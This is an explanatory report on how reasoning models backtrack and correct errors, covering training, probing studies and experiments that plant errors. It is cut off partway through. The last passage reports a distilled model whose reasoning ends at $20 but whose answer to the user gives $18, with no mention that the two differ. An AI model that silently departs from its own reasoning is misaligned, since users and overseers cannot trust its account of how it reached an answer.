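# How Thinking Models Correct Their Own Errors: Mechanisms, Theory and Tests

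## What self-correction in thinking models is, and four explanations of it

A thinking model, also called a reasoning model, is a language model that its developers have trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The full text of that reasoning for one problem is the trace. Traces often contain a step that the model later takes back, and sometimes this turns a wrong result into a right one. Suppose a shop has 17 boxes of 24 pencils and gives away 60 pencils, and the question is how many remain. A trace might run like this (an invented example):

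> 17 boxes of 24 pencils make 17 × 24 = 398 pencils. The shop gives away 60, so 398 − 60 = 338 remain. Wait, 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so 17 × 24 is 408, not 398. Then 408 − 60 = 348. The answer is 348.

Self-correction means going from an error to a right result without outside help, as in this example. Backtracking is broader and covers any reconsidering or retracting of an earlier step, whether or not that step was wrong. A model that writes "Wait" and then rechecks a correct product has backtracked without self-correcting. In silent recovery, the model makes an error in its trace and never corrects it in words, but still gives the right final answer.

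### How a model writes a trace, and how training shapes it

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes the problem and everything written so far as input and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a decision process. The state at step *t* is the question plus the tokens so far, *s*ₜ = [*q*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁], and the next state adds *o*ₜ to the end.

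The model cannot delete anything it has written. Once 398 is in the trace, it is part of the input to every later step, and the model can correct it only by writing more text. Explaining the correction therefore means answering two questions. Why did "Wait" become probable after 338, where "The answer is" would have been an ordinary continuation? And why did 408 become probable a few tokens later, when the model had produced 398 as the product the first time?

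Part of the answer must lie in training. In outcome-based reinforcement learning the reward depends on the final answer only, not on the steps. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in this way directly from a base model, that is, a model with pretraining but no training yet to reason at length. As DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the procedure, the model writes 16 traces for each question, and a rule compares each final answer with the known one. (A second reward, of equal weight, covers formatting.) The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, then gives trace *i* an advantage

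*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of 16 traces on the pencil problem end in 348 and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right trace gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right traces and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones. All tokens in a trace share its advantage. The trace above ends in 348, so the update reinforces both its "Wait" and its mistaken 398. Training can separate the two only over many traces, if those with "Wait" at such a point reach the right answer more often than those without it. If all 16 traces fail, their rewards don't differ and there is nothing to learn from, so this training can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally.

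Nothing in the reward refers to errors or to noticing them, then. That is why the behaviour needs explaining at all.

Many of the models whose internals researchers have studied learned less directly, through distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples from the R1 project, and these models learned to imitate the text of traces, including "Wait". *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), for instance, examines distilled models with 14 and 8 billion parameters, whereas R1 itself has 671 billion. The leading commercial models are harder to study because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw traces, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Most claims about "thinking models" in this field are about open-weight models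 of modest size, and every researcher interviewed for the article accepted that negative findings, especially on small open models, may not carry over to the newest systems.

### Detecting, locating, deciding and repairing

To correct 338 to 348 by finding its own error, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the faulty step, decide to revise it, and repair it. It can succeed at one of these and fail at the next. A model might write "Wait, that seems low", recheck the subtraction, find it sound and answer 338, having detected an error without locating it. It might work out that the product should be 408 and note the mismatch, but fail to revise and still answer 338. Or it might fail at the repair, replacing 398 with 418. A model might also reach 408 on a second pass without anything in the network having marked 398 as wrong.

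*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separates self-correction into detection, localization and correction. Li tested three older, non-thinking models on 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Li collected each model's wrong solutions and asked the model to judge or correct them, with and without a hint about the faulty step.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Judged wrong | Corrected, no hint | Corrected, with hint | Corrected within three rounds |
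|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |

GPT-3.5 flagged eight times the share of its errors that Claude did but corrected no more of them. Li concludes that detection does not predict correction. But Li gave the models only wrong solutions, so a model that tended to answer "incorrect" would score well on detection even if it couldn't tell wrong solutions from right ones. It also meant that changing an answer could never make a right one wrong. Li also states that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30 with hints, though this is far too few cases to mean much.

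The hints came from the models themselves and were probably poor. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that models generally struggled to find logical mistakes but did better on five reasoning tasks when given the true location. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports the same weakness with students' solutions. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) therefore calls locating the error the binding constraint. That may be too strong. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini corrected 16.9% of wrong solutions when told only that they were wrong, and 19.9% when a separate detector also marked the suspect tokens. The detector's marks were approximate, but even with them about four in five solutions stayed wrong. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables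 Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, obtained a larger improvement, of 20 to 40%, by having the model write discrete steps, name the first wrong one and sample a new continuation from the step before it. In that test, an outside oracle had already determined that the reasoning was wrong.

The decision to revise has received less attention. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions, judged each answer with a yes or no, and answered again. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had judged wrong and 27% of the wrong answers it had judged correct. Only about 28 to 40% of the changed answers were right, whatever the verdict. The verdict largely determined whether the model revised, but had little to do with whether the revision worked. The model had no reasoning trace to review on these factual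 questions, so the result applies to the pencil problem only by analogy.

### From failed reviews to the "aha moment"

Before thinking models, the evidence on self-correction was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) defined intrinsic self-correction as a model's attempt to correct its answer without external feedback. They prompted models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again using the review. On a sample of 200 GSM8K questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed its answer, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse.

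Earlier studies had reported gains from the same kind of prompting. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains came from using the correct answers to decide when to stop. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% under this procedure, because the prompting ended once the model had the right answer, so it had no chance to change that answer to a wrong one. They concluded that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning", which is a failure of detection in the terms used above.

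DeepSeek's paper of January 2025 seemed to show the missing ability to self-correct arising by itself. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew longer and more reflective. The paper prints a trace on the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x in which the model breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again. The algebra printed before the interruption is correct, and the first step after it is the same squaring as before. The most famous example of self-correction therefore shows only backtracking as printed, though some lines are missing and may have contained the error.

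*DeepSeek-R1* also reports that ten reflective words became five to seven times as frequent over the training run. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum trace length at about step 8,200, so it is hard to tell how much of the spike came from a new strategy and how much from the longer limit.

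Liu and colleagues soon cast doubt on the "aha moment". They ran the base model behind R1-Zero on 500 mathematics questions and found that it wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek acknowledges in an appendix that this model's pretraining data included a significant volume of reasoning traces. R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model, but its reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. Liu and colleagues attributed part of the growth in trace length to GRPO as commonly implemented. The algorithm divides by the length of the trace, so a long wrong trace receives a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one.

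Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. Models mostly learn it from training text. These results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning produces the word, but they don't show what the word does in models that use it.

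### Four explanations

There are four broad accounts of what happens between 338 and 348. The grouping and names are this report's own, and more than one account can be true at once.

The **error-monitor explanation** is that the model detects that a step is wrong and that this signal causes the backtracking. After 398, the network's internal state differs from what it would have been after 408, and the difference makes "Wait" more probable. Had the first product been right, the model would very probably have gone straight to its answer. A finding by Kou and colleagues partly fits this explanation. In the open 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, after reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 73.7% of passages that ended in a planted arithmetic error and 25.4% of matched passages without one. The word is more likely after an error, but its appearance after a quarter of correct passages means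 that either the monitor is noisy or something else also produces "wait".

On the **confidence explanation**, the model keeps checking until its internal confidence is high enough, whether or not there is an error. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) describes thinking models in roughly this way, as verifying and exploring alternatives until they are confident of a final answer. The model writes "Wait" because its confidence in 338 is below some threshold, and ends the trace because its confidence in 348 is above it. The error matters only to the extent that it lowers confidence, and a correct but awkward product could set off the same check. This would explain why DeepSeek-R1 tends to re-verify a solution several times before finishing. It explains less well why many of those checks are so similar, as the paper also reports, since repeating the same working gives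 little new ground for confidence.

Under the **recomputation explanation**, the model reaches 408 by solving the problem again, not by finding its error. In the trace, it splits the product into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, which is an easier calculation. It never establishes what went wrong in the first multiplication, and "not 398" only records that the two results differ. Li suggests that Claude-3-Haiku, which flagged a tenth of its errors but corrected more than a quarter, may have been correcting them by accident this way. Solving a problem again can improve accuracy without any review. When Huang and colleagues took the majority vote of nine independent GPT-3.5 answers, accuracy on GSM8K was 88.2%, against 76.7% for a single answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rejects a version of this explanation in which the model ignores the trace and solves the problem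 afresh in its final answer, citing tests in which models often recover from planted errors.

The last explanation, the **habit explanation**, is that backtracking phrases are a learned style with little effect on the answer. On this view, the model writes "Wait" because the text it learned from has "Wait" in such places, and it would have reached 348 anyway. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, interviewed by Quanta Magazine, calls the intermediate text "mumblings" whose meaning may be incidental to any reasoning. The same article cites a study of open models in which 30 to 60% of the steps had minimal causal impact on the answer. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses this criticism and attributes one prominent set of results, from Apple, to a quirk in models that are now obsolete. In the pencil trace, the habit explanation is plausible only for the word "Wait" itself, because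 the line after it contains 408, which the final subtraction uses.

The four explanations mostly address different parts of the process. The error monitor and confidence accounts are rival explanations of what triggers a correction, though they are hard to separate, since a drop in confidence just after a bad step could itself serve as a monitor. The recomputation account concerns the repair, and the habit account concerns whether words such as "Wait" have any effect. In a single trace, low confidence could make a check likely, habit could supply the word "Wait", and a fresh multiplication could supply the answer. None of the four is a first-principles theory, which would derive the behaviour mathematically from the network's architecture, data, objective and learning rule.

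### Reading and altering activations

Because all four explanations are compatible with the same text, researchers cannot distinguish between them by reading a trace, so they study activations, the numbers that a network computes at each token and layer. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. The state of the computation at any token and layer is therefore a long list of numbers, *h*.

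A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from *h*. To look for an error signal in the pencil problem, researchers would record *h* just after the product in thousands of traces, label each product right or wrong, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w*·*h* + *b* is high for wrong products. They usually measure a probe's success on traces not used for fitting, using the AUROC, which is the chance that a random wrong case scores higher than a random right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

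Kumaran and colleagues placed such a probe at the line break directly after Gemma's answer. It predicted whether the model would endorse that answer with an AUROC of 0.986, against 0.908 for the best combination of outward signs such as stated confidence. They also tested how well the probe could predict which wrong answers would become correct when the model changed them. Here the probe reached 0.614, while the outward signs did no better than chance (0.475). The model's internal state therefore contains some weak information about whether it can repair an error.

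A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The researcher fits *w* from outside the network, and the network's later layers may do nothing with that direction in *h*. Kumaran and colleagues found that a probe could read the signal at some positions after the line break where their interventions indicated that it had no causal role. The probe may also be detecting something other than error. Long multiplications go wrong more often than short ones, so a probe that picked up only the difficulty of the product would still score well as an error detector.

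Testing whether a model uses the information in its activations requires changing them and observing the output. Steering replaces an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a fixed vector and α sets the strength. For example, *v* might be the average difference between activations just before "Wait" and activations elsewhere. If the model then backtracks more, *v* has some influence on backtracking. Ablation removes a component of the network or a direction in its activations. Removing a direction *v* of length 1 changes *h* to *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*. Patching copies activations from one run into another. When Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the information about Gemma's answer and then patched in the intact activations at the line break, the model's error detection recovered. This is evidence that those activations play a causal role in error detection, which a probe could not have provided.

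Interventions can mislead too. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an error signal that a probe can read but that is not useful for steering the reasoning, and concludes that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. But in one of its tests, blending in activations from a correct trace reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy to zero. An edit that disrupts the whole computation is weak evidence about whether the model used one signal within it. An ablation can also be too narrow. If removing a signal in one place changes nothing, the model may still be using a copy elsewhere. In Gemma, the evaluative signal was present at both the line break and the last token of the answer, and only ablating both together revealed this.

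## What unaltered reasoning traces show

The simplest way to study self-correction is to let a model solve many problems, mark where it backtracks, and compare the traces that end in right answers with those that end in wrong ones. The results depend heavily on what counts as backtracking. *The Value Axis* (2026) counts a trace as backtracking if it contains any of 13 phrases, such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "I made a mistake". By this definition, 35% of 4,550 traces on AIME problems backtrack. Other definitions put the share anywhere from under 3% to well over 90%.

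### Early repairs and late clusters

In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) had Qwen3-8B, an open thinking model with 8 billion parameters, attempt the 60 AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 a hundred times each. They split the 6,000 traces into lines, typically 330 to 405 per trace. The same model, with its thinking mode off, then labelled each line as continuing, stalling, backtracking or exiting, and gave a confidence for each label. They used the confidence for "backtracking", from 0 to 100, as a severity score. Lines that score below 10 mostly continue or verify a calculation, while lines above 60 tend to contain explicit reconsideration. They grouped consecutive backtracks into one burst when each started within 500 words of the previous one.

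One excerpt in the paper shows such a burst. The problem asks for the smallest positive *m* for which *m*⁴ + 1 is a multiple of 17². The model tried *m* = 2 + 17*t* and arrived at 15·17*t* ≡ −16 (mod 17²), which has no solution because the left side is a multiple of 17 and −16 is not. It pointed out that this contradicted Hensel's lemma, which guarantees a solution here, and wrote "Wait, wait, maybe my error is in the initial steps". It then correctly traced the error to its expansion of (2 + 17*t*)⁴ + 1. The constant should have been −17, since 2⁴ + 1 = 17. The trace ended with 134 instead of the correct answer, 110. But 134⁴ + 1 is also a multiple of 17², so the model seems to have repaired the expansion and then missed the smaller solution. A wrong final answer therefore doesn't show that the backtracking before it failed.

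The table gives the main comparisons between right and wrong traces, using severity thresholds between 20 and 40.

| | 2024, right | 2024, wrong | 2025, right | 2025, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 5,752 | 14,898 | 6,385 | 14,627 |
| Traces with at least one backtrack | 93–96% | over 99% | 94–96% | over 99% |
| Median position of the first backtrack | word 2,000 | word 3,000 | word 1,700 | word 2,500 |
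| Share of lines that backtrack in the last twentieth of the trace | 4–5% | 21–25% | about 3% | 13–15% |
| Bursts of two or more (threshold 20) | 1.90 | 4.78 | 2.26 | 4.52 |

Nearly every trace backtracks at least once, so the presence of backtracking is a poor predictor of the outcome. Correct traces backtrack earlier and have mostly stopped by the end. In their last lines, incorrect traces backtrack about five times as often as correct ones. Rezazadeh and Davoodi conclude that early, isolated repairs are compatible with success and that late clusters of repairs are a sign of unstable reasoning.

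The burst counts are weaker evidence for this than they look. Wrong traces are more than twice as long, and dividing the average number of bursts by the median length gives roughly one burst per 3,000 words in every column. The difference at the end of the trace is stronger evidence because it is a rate per line, but part of it may arise because a model that has settled on an answer spends its last lines writing that answer up.

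Rezazadeh and Davoodi also tried to filter out wrong traces. Without a filter, 73.2% of the 2024 traces and 64.5% of the 2025 traces were right. A burst-based filter raised these shares to 77.8% and 68.0% among the traces it kept. A filter that used only the number of backtracks per 1,000 words did slightly better (78.3% and 70.2%), and so did discarding every trace longer than 12,000 words (80.6% and 71.7%). In several tests, burst measures added statistically significant information to simple counts, but it was of little practical use once the whole trace was available.

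A single severe backtrack is weak evidence that a trace is wrong. In the 2024 set, 55.2% of the lines scoring between 60 and 70 came from wrong traces. The paper compares this with a base rate of 26.8%, which is the share of traces that were wrong. The right comparison is the share of all lines that came from wrong traces. Wrong traces are longer, and that share must be something like half, so a severe backtrack raises the odds that a trace is wrong only slightly.

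Wrong traces were also longer and had more bursts in 11 other combinations of model and problem set, though the difference was small on graduate-level science questions (for Qwen3-8B, 0.77 bursts in correct traces and 1.05 in wrong ones). Each model labelled its own traces, and there was no human-labelled standard to check the labels against.

The error-monitor explanation predicts early, isolated repairs, in which the model detects a slip, fixes it and moves on. Late clusters fit the confidence explanation, since a model that never becomes confident enough would keep checking until it ran out of ideas or space. They fit the error-monitor explanation equally well if the model repeatedly detects a real error that it can't repair. They can also fit the habit explanation if the traces the model learned from had more "Wait" in passages where the writer was struggling.

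### Changes of approach

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for something narrower than backtracking, namely a change of approach in the middle of a trace. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, and collected more than a million traces over the course of training. The tasks were competition mathematics (the MATH-500 problem set), cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. A trace had a "shift" if it contained an explicit cue such as "wait" and also a material revision of the earlier plan. A keyword search checked for the cue and GPT-4o judged the revision, with "no shift" as the default in doubtful cases.

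Shifts occurred in 6.3% of traces overall, and in most settings those traces did worse.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
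| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Shifts also did not become more helpful as training went on. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro defined a formal "aha moment" to test for this more strictly. A problem qualified at a given training stage if all earlier versions of the model had failed on it and rarely shifted, and if traces with a shift now did better than the average trace. In mathematics, fewer than 0.6% of the combinations of problem and training stage qualified, even at the thresholds that a search had picked as best. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro call shifts "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" and reject the idea that shifts are a mechanism for self-correction.

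That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The prompt for mathematics capped each output at 750 tokens, whereas the Qwen3-8B traces above averaged about 9,000 words, and GPT-4o saw only the first 4,096 characters of the reasoning. The human raters who checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 20 traces were told to answer "no" if the model made only minor arithmetic fixes. Under that rule, replacing 398 with 408 in the pencil problem does not count as a shift, so the study provides little evidence about the most ordinary kind of self-correction.

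Apart from DeepSeek-R1, the models in the study also barely qualified as thinking models. Training raised their accuracy in mathematics by only 4 to 8 percentage points, and Kou and colleagues found that this sort of training seldom introduces "wait" in a model that did not already use it. The paper gives two irreconcilable figures for the share of DeepSeek-R1's traces that contain a shift, 0.25% or less in the text and 4.96% in a summary table.

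The measured rate also depends on the choice of problems. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, counted 0.03 substantive "aha" events per problem on MATH-500, which is close to d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's rate, but 0.32 per problem on the harder AIME 2024. Problem sets on which models seldom need to change course provide little evidence of how well they do it.

Taken at face value, rare and mostly unsuccessful shifts fit the habit explanation best and are evidence against a reliable error monitor. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* reports a larger comparison of ten thinking models on mathematics and science, in which more reviewing of earlier steps also went with lower accuracy. But none of this shows that backtracking is harmful, or even that it fails to help.

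### Why helpful backtracking can go with failure

Models err more often on hard problems, and they also backtrack more often on them. This creates a selection effect, because traces with backtracking come disproportionately from hard problems. Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces on easy problems and 1,000 on hard ones, with the following invented results.

| | Traces | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
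| Easy, no backtracking | 900 | 810 | 90% |
| Easy, backtracking | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Hard, no backtracking | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Hard, backtracking | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| All, no backtracking | 1,300 | 890 | 68% |
| All, backtracking | 700 | 275 | 39% |

Traces with backtracking are more accurate than traces without it on both easy and hard problems. But they are far less accurate when the easy and hard problems are combined, because 600 of the 700 traces with backtracking are on hard problems.

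Something similar happened in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's data. Across all three tasks combined, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of those without. But about five in six of the shifted traces were on Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift.

One remedy is to compare traces on the same problem, which d'Aliberti and Ribeiro did with a regression that gives each problem its own baseline. In mathematics, the gap shrank from 18.4 percentage points to about 8.3 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 37.9 to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama. More than half of each gap therefore came from which problems the shifts occurred on. On crosswords, where shifts had seemed to help, the remaining advantage was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

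The rest of the gap could still be a selection effect, because traces on the same problem differ in whether they contain an error. Suppose a model produces 100 traces on one problem. In 60, it makes no error, doesn't backtrack and answers correctly. In the other 40, it makes an early error. It backtracks in 30 of these and recovers in 15, while the 10 without backtracking all end wrong. Accuracy is then 50% with backtracking (15 of 30) and 86% without (60 of 70), even though backtracking raised the number of correct answers from 60 to 75. Comparing traces within the problem would therefore make backtracking look harmful when it helped, however many traces were sampled.

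Comparing the first and last answers within one trace avoids part of the difficulty, because each trace serves as its own baseline. Guo and colleagues did this for eleven recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, which are pictures that encode a word or phrase. Every model's last answers were more accurate than its first, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, for instance, corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and changed 5.9% of its right ones to wrong ones.

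These gains include the effects of everything that happened after the first answer, not just backtracking. Some are also based on very little text. For example, the visible reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 105 characters per puzzle. Still, the gains are some evidence against the view that second thoughts are mostly harmful.

The same study supports the distinction between detecting an error and repairing it. Depending on the model, 33 to 67% of the traces that explicitly noted a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards. The models also abandoned 8 to 60% of the better interpretations they had found. ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro abandoned the largest share, 653 of 1,084.

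In some models, however, backtracking is associated with success rather than failure. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that reason in hidden vectors instead of text. Backtracking here means that a model's leading answer changes and then stays changed. The models backtracked in 32% of cases and were 34% more accurate in those cases than in the rest. In 72% of the backtracking cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, which suggests that the models were moving away from superficial matches.

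d'Aliberti and Ribeiro themselves found that prompting for reconsideration could help even though spontaneous shifts went with failure. They queried Qwen2.5-1.5B a second time with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers going from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The model got a second attempt as well as a "Wait", so the recomputation explanation accounts for the gain at least as well as any sensitivity to errors.

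### Reading correctness from activations

A trace may leave out information that the network has computed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, asked whether a model's activations reveal if an intermediate answer is right. They studied five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B, an open thinking model trained with reinforcement learning.

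To get labelled examples, they cut each trace into chunks wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted each chunk's answer, if it had one, and compared it with the known solution. They merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. In the pencil problem, the first chunk would end with 338 and be labelled "wrong", and the second would end with 348 and be labelled "right".

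Zhang and colleagues took the last layer's activations at the final token of each chunk and trained a small classifier on them to estimate the probability that the answer is right. The classifier could have a hidden layer, but in many cases the best version had none, which makes it a linear probe.

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on a set of logic questions, although the paper's text claims more than 0.7 throughout. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillation did best on AIME, at over 0.9, but that test had only 104 chunks from 25 problems. The probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers with an estimate of 0.8 were right. A probe trained on one set of mathematics problems usually worked on another, but transfer from mathematics to logic was poor. For the Llama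 model, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.56 on the logic questions, barely better than guessing.

The activations thus contain information about correctness, which both the error-monitor and confidence explanations require. It is less clear that this information is about *errors*, because the chunks come from many different problems and the probe may instead be detecting how difficult each problem is.

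Comparing answers within a trace would be a better test, but most traces allow few such comparisons. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* that, across three 32-billion-parameter models, the average trace proposes an answer about eight times, but about 87% of traces contain only one distinct answer. When every proposal in a trace is the same, they are all right or all wrong, so a probe can classify them without detecting any change between them.

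Zhang and colleagues also applied a probe before the model had reached its intermediate answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy for the Llama distillation was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway through and 79% at the end. They interpret this as evidence that the model encodes the correctness of answers it has not yet written. The figures are weak support, because about 77% of the answers in the training data were right and a classifier that always predicted "right" would have been right about as often. Even a real early signal need not concern the coming step, since other probes predict failure from the first step of a trace, before there is any error to detect.

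Their last experiment bears more directly on the confidence explanation. They cut each completed trace off at the first answer to which the probe gave a probability above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the traces were 19% shorter. At 0.85, accuracy was 88.2% and the traces were 24% shorter. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was clearly worse, with 82.5% accuracy compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar trace length.

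Zhang and colleagues conclude that models encode correctness but fail to use it. Their experiment shows at least that the model often keeps checking after its activations indicate that its answer is very probably right. This is evidence against a version of the confidence explanation in which the model stops as soon as its confidence is reasonably high. It is consistent with a version in which the threshold is very high, and with the habit explanation. The experiment also does not rule out that the model makes some use of the signal, since a model could stop sooner when the signal is strong and still not stop soon enough.

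A probe on the non-thinking Llama 3.1 8B did much worse than one on its distilled counterpart, which might mean that training on long traces strengthens the signal. But the comparison was uneven, because the non-thinking model wrote short solutions with one answer each.

### Predicting the next backtrack

Researchers can also probe for backtracking itself. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, used an automated pipeline to find chunks of reasoning that revise an earlier step. These chunks made up 3 to 10% of the total and were highly autocorrelated, meaning that one tends to follow another. This clustering is consistent with the bursts in the Qwen3-8B traces.

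The study then compared two ways of predicting backtracking. Predictions from surface features of the text reached an AUROC of up to 0.80. Linear probes on the activations did better, both at recognizing a backtrack in progress and at predicting that one would start in the next step. But the probes were still far from reliable. They caught at most 47% of the cases at a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of the other chunks. If 5% of chunks are backtracks, that means about 24 correct alarms and 48 false ones in every 1,000 chunks.

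The study concludes that backtracking reflects a structured internal regime and is more than superficial wording. This counts against the simplest habit explanation, that "Wait" appears almost at random, but not against the possibility that the model has learned to write "Wait" after a certain kind of passage. The network computes the probability of "Wait" from its activations, so the activations must contain some trace of the word just before it appears, whatever its cause. A prediction one step ahead is more informative, but a learned habit would make that possible too.

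### Confidence, error and difficulty vary together

Measuring confidence directly might separate the explanations. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro came close to this when they related shifts to entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. If low confidence triggers backtracking, traces with high entropy should contain more shifts. On crosswords, an increase of one standard deviation in entropy roughly doubled the odds of a shift, but in mathematics the same increase multiplied the odds by 0.58. The mathematics result seems to count against the confidence explanation, but average entropy over a whole trace is a rough measure of confidence in an answer, because a model can be unsure how to phrase a sentence and still be quite sure of the number in it.

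In unaltered traces, the possible causes of "Wait" tend to occur together, so better measures alone would not show which one is responsible. A difficult multiplication makes a wrong product more likely, lowers the model's confidence in whatever product it writes, and resembles the places where "Wait" was common in the training text. "Wait" will therefore be more frequent after wrong products whether the model responds to the error, to its own uncertainty or to the resemblance. The words that follow "Wait" also don't show whether the model located the error or simply multiplied again.

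Testing whether 398 itself causes "Wait" requires two traces that are identical up to the product, one continuing with 398 and the other with 408. Independently sampled long traces almost never match word for word up to the error, so researchers have to create the pair by writing the wrong number into a trace themselves.

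## Experiments that plant errors in the reasoning

When a researcher writes "17 × 24 = 398" into a model's reasoning, nothing in the input marks the text as inserted. The model computes its activations from the text alone and has no separate record of which tokens it generated. Any systematic difference between its continuations after 398 and after the correct answer, 408, is therefore an effect of the error.

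A thinking model ends its reasoning with a special marker and then writes an answer for the user, often with further working. Each run therefore gives two results to check, one from the reasoning and one from the answer. If the reasoning ends with 348, the model corrected the error while reasoning. If the reasoning ends with 338 but the answer is 348, the model recovered silently. If both are 338, the error carried through to the answer.

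### Right answers after wrong reasoning

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* reports the fullest experiment of this kind on thinking models. For each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, GPT-5 wrote a short opening in the thinking-aloud style of such models, ending with a deliberate mistake in the first calculation. The researchers placed this opening at the start of the reasoning of four open models: Qwen3-4B and three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A small verification model then compared both the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer with the known solution.

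In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening adds 3 and 4 and gets 6. Continuing from it, the 32-billion-parameter model found 10 eggs left over and ended its reasoning with $20. It then wrote a solution for the user in which 3 + 4 = 7, 9 eggs remain and Janet earns $18, without mentioning that the two results differ.

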